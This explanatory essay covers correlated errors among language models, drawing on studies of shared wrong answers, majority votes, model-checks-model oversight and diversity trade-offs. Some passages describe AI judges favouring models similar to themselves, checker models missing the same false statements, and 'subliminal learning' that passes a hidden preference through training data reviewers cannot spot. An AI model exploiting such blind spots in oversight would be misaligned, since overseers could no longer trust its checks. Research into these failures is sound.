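Unemployment doesn't necessarily rise when every firm rejects the same applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people end up without work, but mostly changes who they are. The number of trees that die in a forest isn't fixed in this way, because one applicant's rejection leaves a job for someone else, while a spruce's death doesn't save another tree.

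### How similar language models' mistakes are

Using models from different companies reduces correlation only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked whether they do, using two public sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60 percent of the time in the first set, where random guessing would give 33 percent, and 42 percent in the second, where it would give 13 percent.

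Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right. Their measure is

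κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. For example, two models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, κ is about 0.42. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

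Among 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge is likely to miss mistakes that it would also make.

Language models also give similar answers to questions that have no single right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to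 a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Even answers with clearly different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported. Some of the effect survived this check, and 80.5 percent of 750 responses from newer models still included the river metaphor. But nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be, and changing the prompt made the models' answers more varied. The studies of wrong answers are better evidence of correlated failure, because repeating a metaphor does no harm.

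### What a vote among models is worth

If models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can't correct them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, and the number of independent votes they were worth was

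n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

This is the variance formula in another form, since k correlated votes have the same variance as n_eff independent ones. Adding judges to the panel could not raise n_eff above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

Human annotators are not independent either. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on three such tasks, about twice as many as the models.

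*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The table compares majority votes with the best single model.

| Task | Models voting | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relating two sentences (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | Kohli |
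| The same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | Kohli |
| Choosing the better explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | Kohli |
| Choosing the better of two AI responses | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | Kohli |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* |

These comparisons favour the single model because the researchers picked it after seeing the scores. Someone who has to choose before conditions change may not know which model will perform best afterwards.

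In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program. They had AI agents write it, using different models and programming languages, and 48 versions passed an entry test. Voting among versions showed a clear benefit when compared with an average version rather than the best one. In a million further test cases, two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

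Voting still worked well. On average, a single version failed in 387 cases and a group of three that decided by majority failed in 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every version had to follow, so using another model would probably not have removed those failures.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to see how often they all fail on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), so no vote among them could have got any of those problems right. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1 percent. The estimate is rough because there were only 17 such problems. Combining models rarely beat the best single model, but among groups of similar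 quality, those whose members made different mistakes did better.

### A different checker can be a worse one

Developers often use one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false statement as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each one accepts. If both accept 10 percent and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, about 4.2 percent get past both. An equally accurate checker with a correlation of 0.26 would reduce this to 3.3 percent. But if the less similar checker accepts 15 percent of false statements, 4.3 percent get through, and the advantage is gone.

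The researchers tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The fact that a checker comes from a different company is therefore weak evidence of protection against shared errors.

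Kim and colleagues found the same tension in a simulated job market. Firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company. They did worse with models picked at random, which were less correlated but also less accurate, and worst when every firm used the same model.

### Repairs and spread in AI

An AI company can fix a fault in a shared model once for everyone who uses it through the company's service. Ten different models with the same fault would need ten repairs, so uniformity can shorten the time that users are at risk. But a bad update reaches all of those users at once, and the company can't update copies that people have downloaded and run themselves.

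A model can also pick up a trait by training on text that another model wrote, even if the text has nothing to do with that trait. This is called "subliminal learning". In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a model instructed to love a certain animal paraphrased unrelated text. Training a second model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so a developer could not have caught the problem by reading the data.

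This kind of spread may have narrow limits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. Even if the effect is broader, it requires someone to train one model on another's output, whereas beetles spread on their own. Researchers have not established why different models make similar errors, but so far shared data and methods are a likelier explanation than spread.

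### When variety is worth its cost

Suppose 100 hospitals depend on an AI model that fails in 1 percent of weeks, in all of them at once. They could instead move half the hospitals to a second model that fails in 1.4 percent of weeks. The average hospital would then have a failure in 1.2 percent of weeks, a fifth more than before. The chance that all 100 fail together depends on the correlation between the two models:

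| Arrangement | Average hospital's failure rate | Weeks in which all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Two models, ρ = 0 | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| Two models, ρ = 0.3 | 1.2% | 0.36% |
| Two models, ρ = 0.8 | 1.2% | 0.95% |

If hospitals can send patients to one another, they may be able to manage a week in which half of them fail, but a week in which they all fail may be a disaster. The second model is then worth having at a correlation of 0.3, but at 0.8 it adds failures and prevents almost none of the disasters. If the harm is proportional to the number of hospitals affected, the single better model is the right choice at any correlation.

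Variety is therefore worth paying for when many failures at once are much worse than the same number scattered over time, and when the alternatives are nearly as good and fail on different occasions. Buyers should measure how often the alternatives fail together, because models from different companies can share most of their errors. They can also look for a backup that is less similar to the model than another language model would be, such as a conventional program or a trained person. The hospitals would have to keep those people in practice, which costs money even in the 99 weeks out of 100 when the model works.
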